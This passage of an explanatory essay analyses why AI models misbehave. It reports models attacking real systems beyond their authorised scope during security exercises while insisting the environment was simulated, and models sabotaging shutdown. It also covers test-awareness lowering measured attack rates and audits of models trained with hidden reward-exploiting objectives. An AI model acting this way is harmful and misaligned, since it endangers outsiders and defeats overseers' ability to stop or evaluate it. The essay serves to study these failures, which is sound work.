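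Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias served to get the assigned task done, and suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions. They had no access to the training details and acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

### Similar misconduct with different causes

Anthropic has examined separate incidents in its own security tests, in which a configuration error gave models access to the real internet when they were supposed to have none. In July 2026 it said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

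Its researchers changed the evidence at particular points in each record and ran the models on from there. The effects differed between models:

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Add technical evidence that the internet is real | It says the target may be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acts outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Add one line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It abandons its original route in every replay, but looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
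| Claude Opus 4.7 | Add clues that nobody has authorised the attack | It attacks much less often |
| Internal research model | Begin its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | It stops in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |

Opus 4.7's misconduct comes closest to a misunderstanding. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It behaved differently when clues challenged this assumption. But it almost never checked the assumption, so carelessness played a part here too.

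Anthropic compared how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence during its task with how it interpreted the same evidence in isolation. Fresh copies of the model judged that 79% of the computer outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

Some of this difference may not be bias. Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to assume at first that everything was simulated. Suppose the odds of a simulation were 20 to 1, and each output was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, the odds would still be 10 to 1, and a sensible observer would still call the environment simulated. But five independent outputs would multiply the odds of reality by 32, making reality more likely than a simulation. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900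 actions without seriously reconsidering, which the initial instruction cannot justify.

The model's answers also depended on things unrelated to the evidence. It admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took the admission back and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

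Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool described the model's internal state as indicating a real environment. The model may have had doubts it did not express. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

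### Momentum and the search for another route

Mythos 5 may have continued mainly because it had already started. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances from a harmful action:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
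| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken a clear instruction. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

As with the game-playing agent that ran past the coin, taking a detour would suggest that a model has a goal and not just a habit. The models in these incidents looked for such detours. The internal research model never attacked its targets when Anthropic showed it unambiguous evidence that they were real, but it always began looking for simulated ones instead. Mythos 5 did the same in some replays. This is good evidence that the models' behaviour was organised around completing the task, beyond any tendency to continue what they were already doing.

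But the internal research model would also give up the task when told it could. When its original target went offline, it searched elsewhere and ended up attacking strangers. The researchers replayed this moment with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it quit within four turns every time. If it had aimed to finish at any cost, it would not have quit. It seems to have been doing what it took its instructions to require, with too little regard for anyone else.

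Anthropic calls this recklessness and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But a reckless model is hard to distinguish from one that cares about outsiders and badly misjudges the risk to them, because it is generally hard to infer preferences from behaviour.

### How suspicion of being tested complicates the evidence

To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge by permitted means. The researchers counted how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons models gave when they did not:

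| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

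The GPT models are from OpenAI and the others are from Anthropic. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the reasons for their scores suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were better at overcoming obstacles. Its score may reflect limited skill, so it is weak evidence of the model's aims. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

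Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Suppose two hypothetical models both attack in 40% of runs when they don't suspect such a test, and never attack when they do. If the first is suspicious in 2% of runs and the second in 80%, their measured attack rates are 39% and 8%. The second looks far better, but both would behave the same in real use if neither suspected a test there.

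Looking only at runs in which the model expresses no suspicion of being tested would not fully solve the problem, since models may detect a test more easily in the scenarios that most invite misconduct. They may also suspect a test without saying so.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. Anthropic's view has some independent support from its September assessment, in which adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither set of experiments shows how much each contributes.

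Misconduct can look worse than it is when a model rightly concludes that there is nobody to hurt, because the model may then attack more freely than it would on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its computer's responses were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident, but they add that its attacks in the simulated challenges still went beyond its instructions.

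They also recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation, because models say this when it is false. Mythos 5 did so while attacking a real person. About 0.76% of the traffic in OpenAI's internal use of one of its models showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. The recommendation is a sensible precaution, but an attack on a target the model correctly judged to be fictional is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to real people.

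### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

In other cases, clearer instructions have greatly reduced the misconduct. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Some commentators attributed the sabotage to an instinct for self-preservation.

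Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model was told to complete all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to put allowing the shutdown first, even if the problems remained unfinished, resistance fell to zero.

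If o3 had resisted to preserve itself, it should have had the same motive after the rewording, so the result is strong evidence against self-preservation as the motive. It doesn't show that o3 was merely confused, because a model with a strong tendency to finish its tasks would also resist unless the instructions clearly ruled it out. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat similarly when it usually stopped after a direct order but not after learning the facts.

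Ambiguous instructions don't explain every case of resistance. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade tested more models. Several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. How often they did so depended on the wording of the instruction and where it appeared in the prompt. This sensitivity fits a conflict between instructions better than a fixed determination to survive, but confirming that would take further experiments on each model.

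### Separating consistent errors from variable ones

Testing the third explanation, noise, requires measuring how much a model's errors vary when nothing about the task changes. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts. Squared bias, the consistent part, is the square of the average error. Variance, the variable part, is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean.

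Suppose that the correct answer is 10, and two models each answer four times:

| | Answers | Mean | Consistent part | Variable part | Variable share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14, 14, 15, 13 | 14 | 16 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Model B | 6, 14, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Model A repeatedly errs in the same direction, as we would expect if it had the wrong target, while Model B's errors go in all directions and average to zero.

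*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether highly capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by acting in ways that serve no goal. It measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that varies between attempts. In all the tasks and leading models it tested, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If this continues, some failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

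We can apply the same split to misconduct by counting an attack as an error of 1 and good behaviour as 0. If the attack rate is *p*, the average error is *p*, so the consistent part is *p*<sup>2</sup>. The total error is also *p*, because 1 squared is 1, which leaves *p* − *p*<sup>2</sup> for the variable part. The variable share is therefore always 1 − *p*. For Mythos 5, this gives:

| | Rate of misconduct | Variable share |
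|---|---|---|
| Original test runs | 9 of 43 (21%) | 79% |
| Replays with 16 corrections | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0% |
| The same, with the order not to attack | 3 of 25 (12%) | 88% |

The comparison is rough because the original runs did not all have the same instructions and the first row also includes other kinds of unauthorised action. Still, it suggests that chance strongly influenced whether Mythos 5 started to misbehave but had very little influence on whether it continued.

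The formula also makes any rare misconduct look like noise when the outcome is a simple yes or no, which is a weakness in the measure. A burglar who breaks in only when a window is open, one night in ten, would get a variable share of 90%, even though he breaks in on purpose. Variation between runs can come from differences in opportunity. It can also come from a model pursuing one goal by different routes, in which case measuring the routes would show much more variation than measuring the results.

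A consistent error doesn't prove that a model has a goal either. When GPT-4 decoded ciphers, it consistently replaced unlikely words with likely ones, and a model can misread an ambiguous instruction just as consistently. Separating consistent errors from random ones can show how much of a model's misconduct needs a stable explanation, but distinguishing an aim from a misunderstanding still requires changing the situation, as the replays did.

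### Audits of models with planted objectives

We can't check whether the investigators found the true cause of Mythos 5's misconduct, because we have no known answer to compare theirs with. Researchers can instead train a model to have a particular objective and ask others to find it, just as researchers tested neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, whose workings were already known.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it had learned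 the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and looked for meaningful features inside the network. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

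This should encourage investigators with full access and worry everyone else. But four teams are a small sample, and the training data made the task unusually easy. It contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting, so a team that found a few of these documents had a large part of the answer.

A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, followed in 2026. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering its users or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools and did best with tools that used other models to generate a wide range of prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent much. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found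 behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on example conversations, and additional training against confessing made the behaviours harder to find.

Because these success rates depend on the training method, they may not apply to goals nobody planted. Planted goals may be easier to find, since investigators know there is something to look for, and a behaviour instilled by concentrated training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that builds up across many kinds of training. But planted goals may also be harder to find, because researchers often train these models to hide what they have learned. A goal that arose by accident might not be hidden in this way, and might show up in many different situations.

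Mythos 5's biased reasoning was plain to see in its records once somebody had reason to read them, and the model had received no special training to conceal it. Yet Anthropic had audited the model before release without realising how severe the problem was, partly because none of its tests had given the model both mixed signs of whether the situation was real and a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later searched the training records for the origin of this reasoning, it found examples of it but no single cause.
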